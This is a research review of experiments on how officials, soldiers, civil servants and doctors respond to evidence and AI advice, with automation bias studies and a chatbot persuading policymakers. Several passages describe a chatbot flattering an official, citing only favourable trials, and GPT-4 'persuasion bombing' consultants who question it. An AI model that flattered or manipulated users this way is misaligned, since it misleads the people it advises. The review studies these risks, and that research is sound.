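A chatbot that argues for what an official already wants should meet less resistance. When a table supported their views, Danish councillors' accuracy in reading it rose from about 77% to 92% as the number of rows grew. Many chose the conclusion they preferred even when the table contradicted it. An official might therefore accept a chatbot's faulty reading of the evidence if it supported her position.

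Agreeing with an argument may also make a policymaker more confident, less inclined to look for objections and, as the petition experiments suggested, more willing to act on a view she already holds. A persuader can also attach a new proposal to an existing goal. For example, a minister determined to cut costs may welcome an argument that one contractor is cheapest, even if she had no view about contractors before.

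A chatbot might also flatter an official by calling her plan courageous and saying her critics haven't understood it. If she accepts this, she has less reason to ask those critics what is wrong with the plan. This can happen even if nobody is secretly trying to persuade her, because the chatbot may just follow the wording of her question, as President Lee's opponent suggested Gemini had done.

The experiments with lay participants don't clearly show that chatbots influence people more easily by agreeing with them. In *Levers*, chatbots had a larger effect on people who initially disagreed than on participants as a whole, and tailoring the argument to the listener added little. The scale may partly explain this, since someone who starts at 90 can rise only 10 points, while someone who starts at 20 can rise 80. Agreement ratings can therefore miss much of an agreeable chatbot's effect. Measuring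 people's confidence, whether they check the chatbot's claims and whether they act would detect more of it.

Framing is another way to influence officials without arguing against their positions, and it works on civil servants as well as politicians. Banuri and colleagues asked development staff to choose between a safe and a risky treatment for a new disease. When the text gave the number of lives saved, 22% chose the risky treatment, compared with 65% when it gave the number of deaths. The wording about lives saved didn't state that everyone else would die, so the two versions were not fully equivalent. Discussion in pairs did not reduce the effect in a smaller group of economists.

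### Motives that come with office

Officeholders have motives that online participants lack, and avoiding the political damage of reversing a position is only one of them. A civil servant may want to protect her agency's budget, and a general may have spent years building the unit that a chatbot recommends closing. These motives could make officials harder to persuade, or easier if the chatbot argued for a larger budget or against the closure.

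Accountability can also make officials want more strongly to be accurate. Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler sent letters to US state legislators warning them that false statements could damage their reputations and chances of re-election. Legislators who received the letters were less likely to get a negative rating from fact-checkers. They faced a penalty for being wrong, whereas the Danish councillors only had to prepare an argument for someone who disagreed. Judges also have to justify their decisions, but they answer to higher courts that can overturn poor legal reasoning. The effect of accountability therefore probably depends on what the audience will punish.

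Politicians may lose public support by using AI. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, people who saw the stronger warning were less supportive of politicians using AI to gather information on policy. A minister who expects that reaction might avoid chatbots or use them secretly. If she used them secretly, her colleagues would have less chance to notice one-sided advice.

Officials should also be easier to persuade before they have taken a public position. A minister who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar problem before saying anything in public has no position to defend, but a week after a speech on the subject she does. If the chatbot persuades her before the speech, the motives that would have helped her resist it will instead lead her to defend what it convinced her of. Chatbots' effect on lay participants mostly fades within months, but an official who has committed herself in public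 may keep to the position after she has forgotten the argument for it.

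## How officials revise their views when people bring them evidence

The Danish experiments tested how councillors read tables, but other researchers have shown officials the results of policy evaluations and measured how much the officials revised their estimates. A few also checked what the officials did afterwards. In these experiments people supplied the evidence, not chatbots, but they are the closest available thing to a base rate for persuading officials with evidence.

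### How far a research finding moved Brazilian officials

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments in a total of 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. Brazil's mayors are directly elected and have wide power over local services, so they resemble heads of government more than most participants in such studies do.

One experiment measured the beliefs of 764 officials, about half of them mayors, at conferences of the National Confederation of Municipalities, a non-partisan association. Each official privately estimated on a tablet how much an early-childhood programme would raise children's test scores in their own municipality. They were then offered the result of one of four real trials, from Jamaica, Colombia, Michigan or the United States as a whole, and those who saw it were asked for a new estimate.

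The officials had to bid for the result with lottery tickets for a trip to the United States. They offered 45 of their 100 tickets on average, worth roughly $36, and 99% offered something. If only high bidders had seen the result, the experiment would have measured how the most eager officials responded. The researchers therefore set the price at zero for 80% to 90% of participants, who saw the result whatever they had bid.

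On average, the officials gave about two-thirds of the weight to their earlier estimate and one-third to the trial. A mayor who expected a gain of 0.4 standard deviations and then read about a trial that found 0.7 would move to about 0.5. A Bayesian would do the same if her prior were twice as precise as the trial. Officials who then saw another trial gave it less weight than the earlier one (0.26 compared with 0.37), as they should if they had learned from the earlier one.

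Officials varied widely around this average. About 28% did not change their estimate, 43% moved part of the way towards the trial's result, 13% moved beyond it and 15% moved away from it. Some of this is measurement error, because the tablet accepted answers only in steps of 0.1. An official whose estimate rose from 0.46 to 0.54 would have entered 0.5 both times.

Hjort and colleagues also looked for motivated reasoning and found little sign of it. Officials responded about equally to results that were better and worse than they expected. If anything, they gave slightly less weight to results that confirmed their opinion of the programme, whether high or low.

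### Comparing officials with an ideal learner

The Brazilian experiment recorded each official's best guess but not how sure they were beforehand, so it can't show whether one-third is too much weight or too little. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, measured certainty as well. They surveyed 400 people, mostly at workshops and offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. Only about a fifth were policymakers, such as programme officers and mid-level ministry staff. The others worked for aid agencies or were researchers.

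Participants considered an invented programme to increase school enrolment, which already stood at 90%. They used sliders to assign probabilities to its possible effects, which let them show how unsure they were. They then saw invented results from two studies, including one result that was two points above or below what they had expected. The results came with narrow confidence intervals, wide ones or none. Participants then set the sliders again.

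With this information, the researchers could compare the weight each person gave the new results with the weight an ideal Bayesian would have given them. If a person's prior has a standard deviation of 1 point, for example, an ideal Bayesian would give a study a weight of 0.5 when its standard error is 1 point and 0.2 when it is 2 points. Someone who reduced the weight only from 0.45 to 0.40 would be neglecting uncertainty.

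Vivalt and Coville report two biases. Participants gave more weight to good news than to bad, by 0.17 in an analysis that allowed for some noise in the answers. They also seemed to pay too little attention to the width of the confidence intervals, but this was statistically significant in only one of three analyses. In a simulation, a person with both biases who reads six studies ends up believing that the programme raises enrolment by 4.5 points, while an ideal learner would say 4.1. The biased person's 95% interval is also 31% narrower than it should be.

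It is doubtful that officials have a good-news bias. The estimated bias shrank to 0.08 and was no longer statistically significant when the analysis included only people whose weights were between 0 and 1. The bias did not appear in the Brazilian experiment, which had many more policymakers and used real results.

There is better evidence that officials neglect uncertainty, because the Brazilian officials also responded too little to sample size. The Colombian trial had 1,420 participants and the Jamaican trial had 130. If sample size alone determined how informative a trial was, the officials should have given the Colombian trial 10.9 times as much weight relative to their priors, but they gave it only 1.8 times as much.

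Officials do take some account of uncertainty, though. In another part of the survey by Vivalt and Coville, 308 people divided real money among cash transfers, school meals and further research, knowing that the researchers would carry out one person's choice. Those who saw wide confidence intervals for cash transfers gave them 8.4 percentage points less of the budget.

The same experiment also ran on MTurk, Amazon's marketplace for paid online tasks, so it can serve as a paired experiment. Aid staff and researchers gave new results about 0.16 less weight than the online workers did, as expected if they knew the programmes better or were surer of their views. Policymakers did not differ significantly from the online workers, but the sample included so few policymakers that the true difference could be anywhere from about 0.1 in one direction to 0.2 in the other.

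The policymakers were also more confident in their initial estimates than the researchers and expected larger effects, although they were less familiar with the programmes. This fits Friedman's finding that national security officials were overconfident.

### Which evidence impresses officials

Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos (2026), in *What policymakers want*, asked 1,713 US local government employees to choose between invented programmes shown in pairs. A table described each programme and its evaluation, and the researchers varied the entries at random.

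| Change in the table | Increase in the chance of recommending the programme |
|---|---|
| Large effect instead of none | 28 points |
| Favourable instead of unfavourable political conditions | 8.9 points |
| Low instead of high cost | 5.7 points |
| 5,000 people in the evaluation instead of 20 | 3.2 points |
| Randomised experiment instead of focus group | 2.2 points (not significant) |

Officials were equally impressed by a large effect whether it came from a randomised experiment or a focus group. They also rated the evidence for a programme as more reliable when its effect was large, even if everything else in the table was the same. They were over 10 points more likely to recommend a programme with a large effect when the table gave the effect as a percentage change rather than in percentage points. If a programme cuts evictions from 6% to 4.5%, a persuader can truthfully call this a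 fall of 25% or of 1.5 percentage points.

Only 0.7% of the employees Spohn and colleagues contacted took part, and only 2.5% of the participants held elected office. But a study of US education officials by Nakajima (2021) also found no preference for experiments over observational studies. Those officials did prefer larger studies and studies from places like their own. The Brazilian officials, by contrast, gave no more weight to trials from Colombia and Jamaica than to American ones.

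Toma and Bell (2022), in *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact*, tested whether officials can use figures on a programme's impact to judge its worth. They recruited 191 US federal employees, mostly in senior grades, whose jobs involve evidence about programmes. The employees read about six invented programmes and chose the highest cost at which each would deserve funding. The researchers varied how many people a programme reached, how long its effects lasted and whether it changed a final outcome, such as health, or only an early step, such as clicks on an advertisement.

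The officials' answers had an elasticity of 0.33, where 1 would mean that the value they place on a programme rises in proportion to its impact. At that rate, a programme with ten times the impact is worth only about twice as much to them (10^0.33 ≈ 2.1). The elasticity was 0.21 among 500 Americans from Prolific, so the officials' valuations were closer to proportional than the public's, but still far from it.

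Officials' limited sensitivity to impact could partly reflect what they want, since a new programme may help a career however many people it reaches. But two simple aids made them much more sensitive. The elasticity of their valuations with respect to impact rose by 0.26 when they saw two versions of a programme side by side, and by 0.20 when they had a calculator that converted total cost into cost per person helped. With the side-by-side display, officials would value a programme with ten times the impact almost four times as much.

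The calculator used only numbers the officials already had, so their judgements depend partly on how someone arranges the facts for them, at least when the programmes are invented and no real budget is at stake. Such aids could help an honest adviser correct a bias, or help a persuader draw attention to whichever comparison favoured his side.

### From a briefing to a policy

The other Brazilian experiment tracked what mayors' governments did afterward. In late 2016, 1,818 newly elected or re-elected mayors attended a convention of the same association. The researchers invited 881 of them, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on raising tax revenue. A local presenter described trials in which reminder letters had led more people to pay their taxes, answered questions and handed out a printed summary. About 38% of the invited mayors came.

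Interviewers phoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later, without knowing which mayors had been invited. In the control group, about 32% of respondents said their municipality sent reminders. Hjort and colleagues estimate that attending the session raised this share by 10.3 percentage points. The standard error was 5.3, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about zero to 21.

This estimate applies to mayors who chose to attend. Averaged over all invited mayors, the increase was about 4 points (0.38 × 10.3). In Zaller's terms, most of the invited mayors never received the message, and only some of those who did acted on it.

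Several findings suggest that the evidence itself had some effect. Mayors who attended the session gave more accurate estimates afterward of what the letters achieve, and so did the tax officials in their municipalities, who had not attended. The tax officials also reported about the same increase in reminders as the mayors did, which makes it less likely that the mayors were just telling the interviewers what they wanted to hear.

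But Hjort and colleagues can't rule out that some mayors simply learned that such letters exist, or that a plain recommendation would have worked as well. They also chose an easy case, since the letters are cheap, bring in money and are not obviously controversial, and the mayors heard about them from an organisation they trusted.

Legislators, too, sometimes act on a briefing. Adam Zelizer's *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (2018) reports a field experiment in which staff briefed randomly chosen members of a US state legislature on particular bills. The briefings made members more likely to co-sponsor those bills. Co-sponsoring puts a legislator's support on record, so the effect went beyond a private change of opinion. However, co-sponsoring a bill carries much less political risk than breaking with one's party in a close vote.

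### When officials don't look or don't act

Joshua Kalla and Ethan Porter had much less success when they offered American legislators information about their own voters. Legislators often misjudge what their constituents think. To correct this, Kalla and Porter invited 2,346 legislators to use an online dashboard of opinion in their districts, as they report in *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials* (2021). Despite repeated contact, only 11% opened it, and those who did were no more accurate about their constituents' views afterwards.

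Most legislators never saw the data, so their behaviour doesn't show how they would have responded to it. Those who looked showed no improvement, which is closer to a test of persuasion, but they were a small and self-selected group.

City governments have also left evidence unused after helping to produce it. In *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (2024), Stefano DellaVigna, Woojin Kim and Elizabeth Linos followed 30 US cities that had run 73 trials of small changes to their communications with residents, such as a reworded letter. The cities later adopted a tested version after only 27% of the trials. Stronger evidence did not make adoption much more likely. Adoption depended most on whether the trial had changed a letter the city already sent or had required a new one, which suggests that the obstacle was organisational routine rather than disbelief.

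### Technical questions and standing positions

These results may differ because officials readily change their views on technical questions without a party line, but hardly change them on matters where they already have a position. The studies also differ in several other ways, so there may be other explanations.

| Study | Topic | What the official had at stake | Source | Cost of acting | Result |
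|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hjort and colleagues, beliefs | Preschool programmes | A private estimate | Real trials, at a conference of their own association | None | One-third of the weight on the trial |
| Hjort and colleagues, adoption | Tax reminders | Local revenue | The same association, with known universities | Low | 10 points more adoption among those attending |
| Vivalt and Coville | School enrolment | Nothing | Invented studies | None | Beliefs moved, perhaps too easily on good news |
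| Toma and Bell | Programmes often like those of their own agency | Nothing | Invented programme descriptions | None | Weak response to impact, stronger with aids |
| Zelizer | Bills in the legislature | A public position | Legislative staff | Low | More co-sponsorship |
| Kalla and Porter | Voters' opinions | Their picture of their own voters | Outside researchers | A few minutes | 11% looked, with no gain in accuracy |
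| DellaVigna, Kim and Linos | City communications | Their own service | Their own trials | Low, but higher for new letters | 27% adopted |

The Brazilian and Danish results both fit this reading. Preschool programmes and tax reminders don't divide Brazilian politicians the way private provision divides Danish ones.

Reluctance to change position is a weaker explanation for the legislators in Kalla and Porter's experiment, who were asked only to learn a fact about their districts. A legislator may still resist a poll showing that she has been voting against her constituents' wishes. But the simplest explanation for most of the legislators is that they did not open the link to the poll results.

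The American cities are the clearest exception. Rewording a letter is a very technical change, and the evidence came from the cities themselves, yet they did not keep most of the changes they tested. An official's belief may be easier to change when the question has no party line, but the official may still not act on it.

None of these studies randomly varied the kind of question while keeping the officials and the source the same. Trusted hosts gave simple presentations on the technical topics, while outsiders provided the polling data through an online dashboard. A better test would record officials' positions in advance, then give each official equally strong evidence from the same source on a randomly chosen technical or contested topic. For now, the kind of question plausibly explains whether officials revise their beliefs, but it is a poor explanation of their actions, which seem to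 depend at least as much on attention and effort.

### What a chatbot would share with these treatments

Like the Brazilian briefing, a conversation with a chatbot puts academic research into plain language and leaves time for questions. Hjort and colleagues suggest that mayors don't look up studies partly because they don't know where to find them and have trouble with English and academic prose. A chatbot removes these obstacles. An official who has just asked it a question is also already paying attention, unlike most of the legislators who received a link to a dashboard.

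For any programme an official names, a chatbot can also supply the aids that Toma and Bell tested, along with more statistics. In a warm-up exercise about temperatures, participants in Vivalt and Coville's study moved further towards new data when they saw more figures describing its spread. This is a small parallel to the effect of claim density on lay subjects, although extra statistics about one result are different from extra arguments.

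The chatbot would lack other things that may have helped in Brazil. The mayors' own association hosted the session, universities they had heard of backed it, and mayors took home a printed summary they could show to their tax staff. An official may be less willing to tell her department that an idea came from ChatGPT, since voters can disapprove of politicians who use AI.

The one-third weight that a mayor gives a trial is hard to compare with the 12 or 13 points by which chatbots moved lay subjects. The mayor is moving towards a known number, while a rating of support for a policy has no such target. The two figures therefore don't show whether officials are easier or harder to persuade than lay people.

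The greatest difference is that researchers in the belief experiments chose at random which result each person saw, whereas a persuader would choose the one that best helped their case. The Brazilian data give an idea of how much this choice matters. Officials who had seen only the Jamaican trial of 130 children expected an average gain of 0.51 standard deviations in their own municipality, while those who had seen only the American trial of 4,667 children expected 0.35. The gap of 0.16 is most of what an extra year of high school adds to test scores in Brazil (0.2). A chatbot arguing for preschool spending could produce this gap without making false claims, by citing only the Jamaican trial.

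## How soldiers, civil servants and other professionals respond to AI advice

In the Brazilian and American studies, people brought the evidence to officials. Other experiments have given professionals advice that came from a machine, or that they believed did, and recorded whether they followed it. In most of these, the AI makes a recommendation without arguing for it, so they test advice-taking more than persuasion. Their advantage over the experiments with lay subjects is that the participants do this kind of work professionally or are training for it.

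### Measuring the effect of advice

The usual procedure is to ask a question, record the answer, show the participant some advice and ask again. If the answer is a choice, such as friend or enemy, researchers can count the share of people who switch. If the answer is a number, they can calculate the weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final answer} - \text{first answer}}{\text{advice} - \text{first answer}}$$

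Weight of advice measures how far a person moves from a first answer toward the advice. An official who first says 40, receives advice of 60 and ends at 50 has moved halfway, so the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it completely. The one-third weight that Brazilian officials gave to a trial is on this scale.

Both measures can mislead. An official who goes from 95% to 55% sure that an aircraft is hostile has changed her mind a great deal, but she hasn't switched her answer. The weight of advice becomes erratic when the first answer is close to the advice. Someone who moves from 58 to 62 after advice of 60 has a weight of 2, and if she had started at 60, the formula would divide by zero.

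Neither measure shows whether someone relies on a machine too much. Automation bias means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, and algorithm aversion means rejecting output that is accurate enough to rely on. To identify either, researchers need to know how often the machine is right and how often the person would be right alone.

Suppose an official is right 60% of the time, an AI is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. If she always follows the AI, she will be right 90% of the time, but in 6% of cases (0.6 × 0.1) she will give up a right answer for a wrong one. A researcher who looked only at those cases would conclude that she was biased, even though few strategies would do better.

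### Cadets identifying aircraft

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public in nine countries. The researchers took the public sample from an earlier survey and, to match the cadets, kept only people aged 25 or younger who had attended university.

Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten rounds of 7 or 10 seconds each. In most rounds, a "team member" recommended an answer after participants had given theirs, and they could keep their answer or change it. The researchers randomly varied whether they described this adviser as an AI or a human analyst, whether it had been tested extensively or was still in testing, and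 whether its advice was right.

Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias in the five easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, share of rounds where the advice was wrong (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |

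The last row is the more useful comparison, because people can follow wrong advice only in rounds where the advice is wrong. It adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, trust in AI and background in AI. The 95% confidence intervals are 4.4% to 12.1% for the cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for the public, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

The cadets also paid more attention than the public to how well the adviser had been tested. They switched in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser had undergone extensive testing and in 4.6% when it was still in testing. The public switched about equally often in both cases (11.7% and 11.4%). Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made no significant difference to the cadets. In the Bayesian terms used earlier, the cadets assigned more precision to the message when its source was better tested, as an expert should.

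The public may have followed wrong advice because they found the task hard or weren't trying, rather than because they trusted machines too much, which could explain part of the gap. They scored 52% in the practice rounds, barely better than guessing between the two possible answers, even though these rounds had no time limit. Someone who is guessing has good reason to accept advice from a tested system. Adjusting for practice scores did not remove the gap, but five questions are a crude measure of skill and effort.

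Kahn and colleagues report no difference in algorithm aversion between cadets (44.4%) and the public (45.1%). These figures probably don't measure distrust. The random assignment implies that about half of the AI's recommendations were right. If so, the cadets "rejected" roughly nine in ten of the right ones. But they answered 77% of practice questions correctly, so they can't have started with the wrong answer that often. The count must include many cadets who already had the right answer and had nothing to change.

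The study's implications for senior officers are limited. Its cadets were about 22 years old and were doing a job that in practice falls to fairly junior personnel. They answered in May 2025, while the public had answered in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. The advice was a single recommendation without reasons, so the adviser could not respond to doubts or raise other arguments.

The design also can't show that military training caused the difference, because people weren't randomly assigned to West Point, which selects its students. Cadets also have a professional reason to take an aircraft-recognition task seriously, which members of an online panel lack. Comparing new cadets with those about to graduate would help separate the effects of selection and training, although differences between year groups could still affect the results.

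### How reliance varies with knowledge of AI

The public sample came from *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), which gave the same task to about 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Horowitz and Kahn wanted to know whether people who understand AI better rely on it less. Their index of AI background combined knowledge (two quiz questions), familiarity (how much people had heard or read about AI) and experience (programming, and using applications they recognised as AI).

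They expected people who knew nothing about AI to be wary of it, people who knew a little to rely on it most, and people who knew a lot to rely on it less again. The results fitted this prediction:

| Measure | Switched after AI advice: lowest score | Peak | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall AI background | 20% | 25% | 16% |
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
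| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |

These are predictions from a statistical model that allows the curve to bend only once. The raw switching rates also rise and then fall, so the model didn't create the pattern. But the right-hand end of the curve is uncertain, because only 25 of the roughly 9,000 participants answered both quiz questions correctly.

The curve also includes every switch, whether the advice was right or wrong, so people at the top of the index may have been better at rejecting bad advice or may have rejected good and bad advice alike. Horowitz and Kahn interpret the fall as a move towards appropriate reliance, but switching rates alone can't show that.

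A minister who reads about AI every day and has used a chatbot a few times might be near the peak, particularly on familiarity. This is only a modest concern, though, because the peak is 5 points above the lowest score on the overall index and 10 points above it on familiarity.

Knowledge of AI doesn't seem to explain why the cadets did better. They scored higher on the index than the matched public (0.41 versus 0.25). But when Kahn and colleagues included the index in their analysis of wrong advice, it did not significantly predict who followed that advice, and the difference between cadets and the public remained. The language-model training exercise described earlier supports the same conclusion.

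### Soldiers deciding whether to strike

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, examines a more serious task than identifying aircraft in a survey. According to the abstract reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the researchers built a close replica of an AI system that helps armed forces choose targets and tested it in two experiments on 2,015 Israeli military personnel.

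In experiments described in Shereshevsky's *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from an AI system. The gap was largest when the strike threatened many civilians or much civilian property, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The greater trust in human intelligence contrasts with legal scholars' frequent warning that officers will approve whatever such a system recommends.

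The researchers call this algorithm aversion, but the comparison shows only that participants trusted the AI less than they trusted human officers. Whether they trusted it too little depends on how accurate each source was. The study also found no automation bias, but only in the sense that participants did not favour the AI over a human. They could still have trusted both too much, which this comparison would not detect.

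The cadets, by contrast, treated AI and human advice alike. This may be because they could look at the aircraft and check the advice themselves, at least in the easier rounds, whereas the Israeli participants initially had to take a recommendation to kill someone largely on trust. Once the Israeli participants could see more of the grounds for the recommendation, they also treated the two sources alike. Soldiers may therefore care who gives the advice mainly when they can't check it and a mistake would be grave. This is a guess, because the two studies also differ in country, participants' experience and date. Testing it would require a single experiment that varies both the stakes and the information.

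Survey participants know that no one will die if they approve a strike, and nobody is pressing them to approve more. Some reports on the war in Gaza claimed that Israeli officers took only seconds to approve targets generated by an AI system called Lavender. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong, and that the targets reflected confidence levels that commanders had chosen to accept. If so, an armed force's rules for its officers could matter more than how much each officer trusts the machine.

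Soldiers may also ignore an AI's input. The Australian Army Research Centre describes a project that used realistic battlefield simulations involving lethal force instead of a survey. The project's researchers suggest that people working with an AI system may not always take its data into account, although most researchers in the field assume they do.

The Israeli participants were wary of a recommendation with little explanation, and chatbots produce explanations easily, so these results may not mean that a chatbot would have trouble persuading an officer about a matter of life and death. An explanation can help an officer notice that a recommendation is weak, but it can also make a weak recommendation look well founded, which is what a persuader would use it for.

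### Dutch civil servants

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments on algorithmic advice in the Netherlands, the last of them with 1,345 civil servants (*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, 2023). When other information in the case contradicted a prediction, participants in all three experiments were no more likely to follow it if it came from an algorithm than if it came from a human expert.

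Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also tested for selective adherence, their term for following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype about the person concerned. Participants in the second experiment did this with both algorithmic and human advice, but the civil servants did not. The civil servants took part shortly after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority, partly using a discriminatory algorithm, wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud. The researchers suggest the scandal had made officials more alert to such bias.

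If this explanation is right, officials' response to AI advice depends partly on recent events and could change within a few years. Civil servants in another country, or Dutch civil servants a decade later, may not be as careful. The selective adherence in the second experiment also fits the Danish evidence on motivated reasoning.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Doctors are further from government than soldiers or civil servants, but many medical questions have a known answer, and researchers can compare doctors with different amounts of experience. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggestion that the radiologists believed an AI had produced. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of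 the remaining 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Great | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists misclassified more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. They were working in their own specialty, so this is a serious objection to the idea that expertise would protect officials from bad advice. However, the difference in accuracy between right and wrong suggestions reflects both the help from right ones and the harm from wrong ones. We can't separate these effects without knowing how accurate the radiologists would be on their own.

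The radiologists deferred to the AI far more often than the cadets did. The ten correct suggestions at the start may partly explain this. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. The cadets had no record of good advice, only a description of how much the adviser had been tested. Reading a mammogram also leaves more room for doubt than matching the shape of a wing.

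A minister who has asked a chatbot routine questions for a year and found the answers reliable is more like the radiologists than the cadets. The persuasion experiments with lay subjects lasted minutes, so they could not measure the effect of trust built this way. Someone who controlled the chatbot could let it answer accurately for months and bias its answers only on the one contract he cared about.

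Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) planned a randomised trial to measure automation bias among doctors using ChatGPT-4o (*Trust or Verify?*). They ran it in Pakistan between June and August 2025 with doctors who had received training in AI and were free to ignore the chatbot (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). Some doctors received advice that contained errors, and the others received advice without any.

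KAUST's *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), a talk announcement that appears to describe this trial, reports that accuracy fell by 14 percentage points relative to unassisted doctors. But the trial's comparison group received error-free advice, so the gap could include the benefit of good advice as well as the harm of bad advice. For example, if doctors were right 70% of the time alone, 80% with good advice and 66% with bad advice, the gap between the advised groups would be 14 points, but bad advice would have lowered accuracy by only 4 points. Even so, training in AI and the freedom to ignore the chatbot did not fully protect these doctors from its errors.

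### Citations as a reason to trust

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 doctors working in dermatology, 20 of whom had at least ten years' experience since completing their training. Each doctor first answered 16 questions alone. They then saw an AI's answer with links to guidelines, textbooks or case reports, judged whether each source supported that answer, and gave a final answer. Comparing the doctors' first and final answers shows where the advice improved them and where it made them worse.

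The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% when they answered again with the AI. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. When a doctor was right and the AI was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer 64.6% of the time. No group answered twice without the AI, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking about the question again.

That average conceals a large difference between answers that seemed to have a source behind them and answers that didn't:

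| | At least one source seemed to support the AI | No source seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor was wrong, AI was right: doctor adopted its answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Doctor was right, AI was wrong: doctor kept her answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Checking the sources was sensible, because the AI was right more often when doctors judged that a source supported its answer. But when the AI was wrong and a source appeared to support it, doctors gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases.

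Chanda and colleagues did not assign supporting sources at random, so the sources may not have caused all of this difference. Doctors who were already convinced by the AI's answer may have judged its sources generously, although the researchers told participants to assess the two separately. The numbers in the bottom row are also small. An experiment that attached a supporting source to some wrong answers and not to others would give a firmer estimate.

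The result shows a limit of advising officials to ask a chatbot for its sources. A health minister who clicks on a link can confirm that the report exists and appears to agree with the chatbot, but she won't learn from it whether other reports disagree. She would also be less able than a dermatologist to tell whether a technical source supports the claim.

### When a chatbot defends its answer

None of these advisers could respond when a professional disagreed. *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, a study by researchers at MIT, Harvard and the University of Warwick, comes closer to a real conversation. Consultants at Boston Consulting Group used GPT-4 to analyse an invented company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, reports that the researchers logged 4,339 prompts and examined what happened when 72 consultants tried to check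 the model's work.

When a consultant questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 often defended it with more statistics and other supporting information. If she persisted, it apologised, praised her and assured her that it had been thorough, but kept its conclusion. When she questioned it further, it used a wider mix of claims to credibility, logical argument and friendly language. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing".

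No one had told GPT-4 to persuade the consultants, so the study suggests that advice can turn into persuasion simply because a user challenges it. GPT-4 first responded to challenges with more facts, which is also the approach that worked best on lay subjects in the experiments on claim density. An official who questions a chatbot closely may think she is testing it, while each question brings her more arguments for the same answer.

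But the researchers classified the model's messages, which can be persuasive in style without changing anyone's mind. Walsh quotes one of them, Steven Randazzo, as saying that people end up persuaded or "simply beaten down enough" to accept the output, but he gives no figure for how many consultants did. Measuring the effect would require a comparison group, such as consultants who checked the same answer with a model that replied neutrally.

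Downes, a writer on education and technology, points out that the study's model, GPT-4, dates from 2023, and doubts that the task had a correct answer. If it didn't, GPT-4 may sometimes have been defending a reasonable choice, as a good adviser should. Accounts of the study also differ on its size. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, puts the number of consultants at 244. The figure of 72 may count only those who tried to validate the model's answers.

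A newer chatbot might behave differently. Giving way too easily is also a fault, because a minister could lose a correct warning just by objecting to it. A useful test with officials would measure whether the chatbot changes its answer in response to good objections but not bad ones. Walsh recommends checking a model's output outside the chat, which would also help an official judge whether the chatbot had changed its answer for a good reason.

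### AI-written letters to legislators

The studies so far tested advisers, clinicians and soldiers, but Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, political scientists at Cornell, tested elected politicians. In 2020 they sent 32,398 emails to about 7,200 US state legislators, as they describe in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*. Students wrote some of the emails, arguing the left-wing or right-wing side of six issues: gun control, reproductive rights, education, health care, policing and taxes. GPT-3, a model released two years before ChatGPT, wrote the rest, using the students' letters as examples. Kreps and Kriner did not tell the legislators that they were part of an experiment, which raises ethical questions.

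Overall, legislators' reply rates to the two kinds of letter differed by only 2 percentage points. The rates were almost identical on gun control and health policy. On education, the AI's letters got slightly more replies, but the difference was not statistically significant. On policing, reproductive rights and taxes, legislators replied to the AI's letters about 4 percentage points less often. Some of those letters contained obvious mistakes. One introduced its author as Rebecca Johnson, a single father, which made at least one legislator suspicious.

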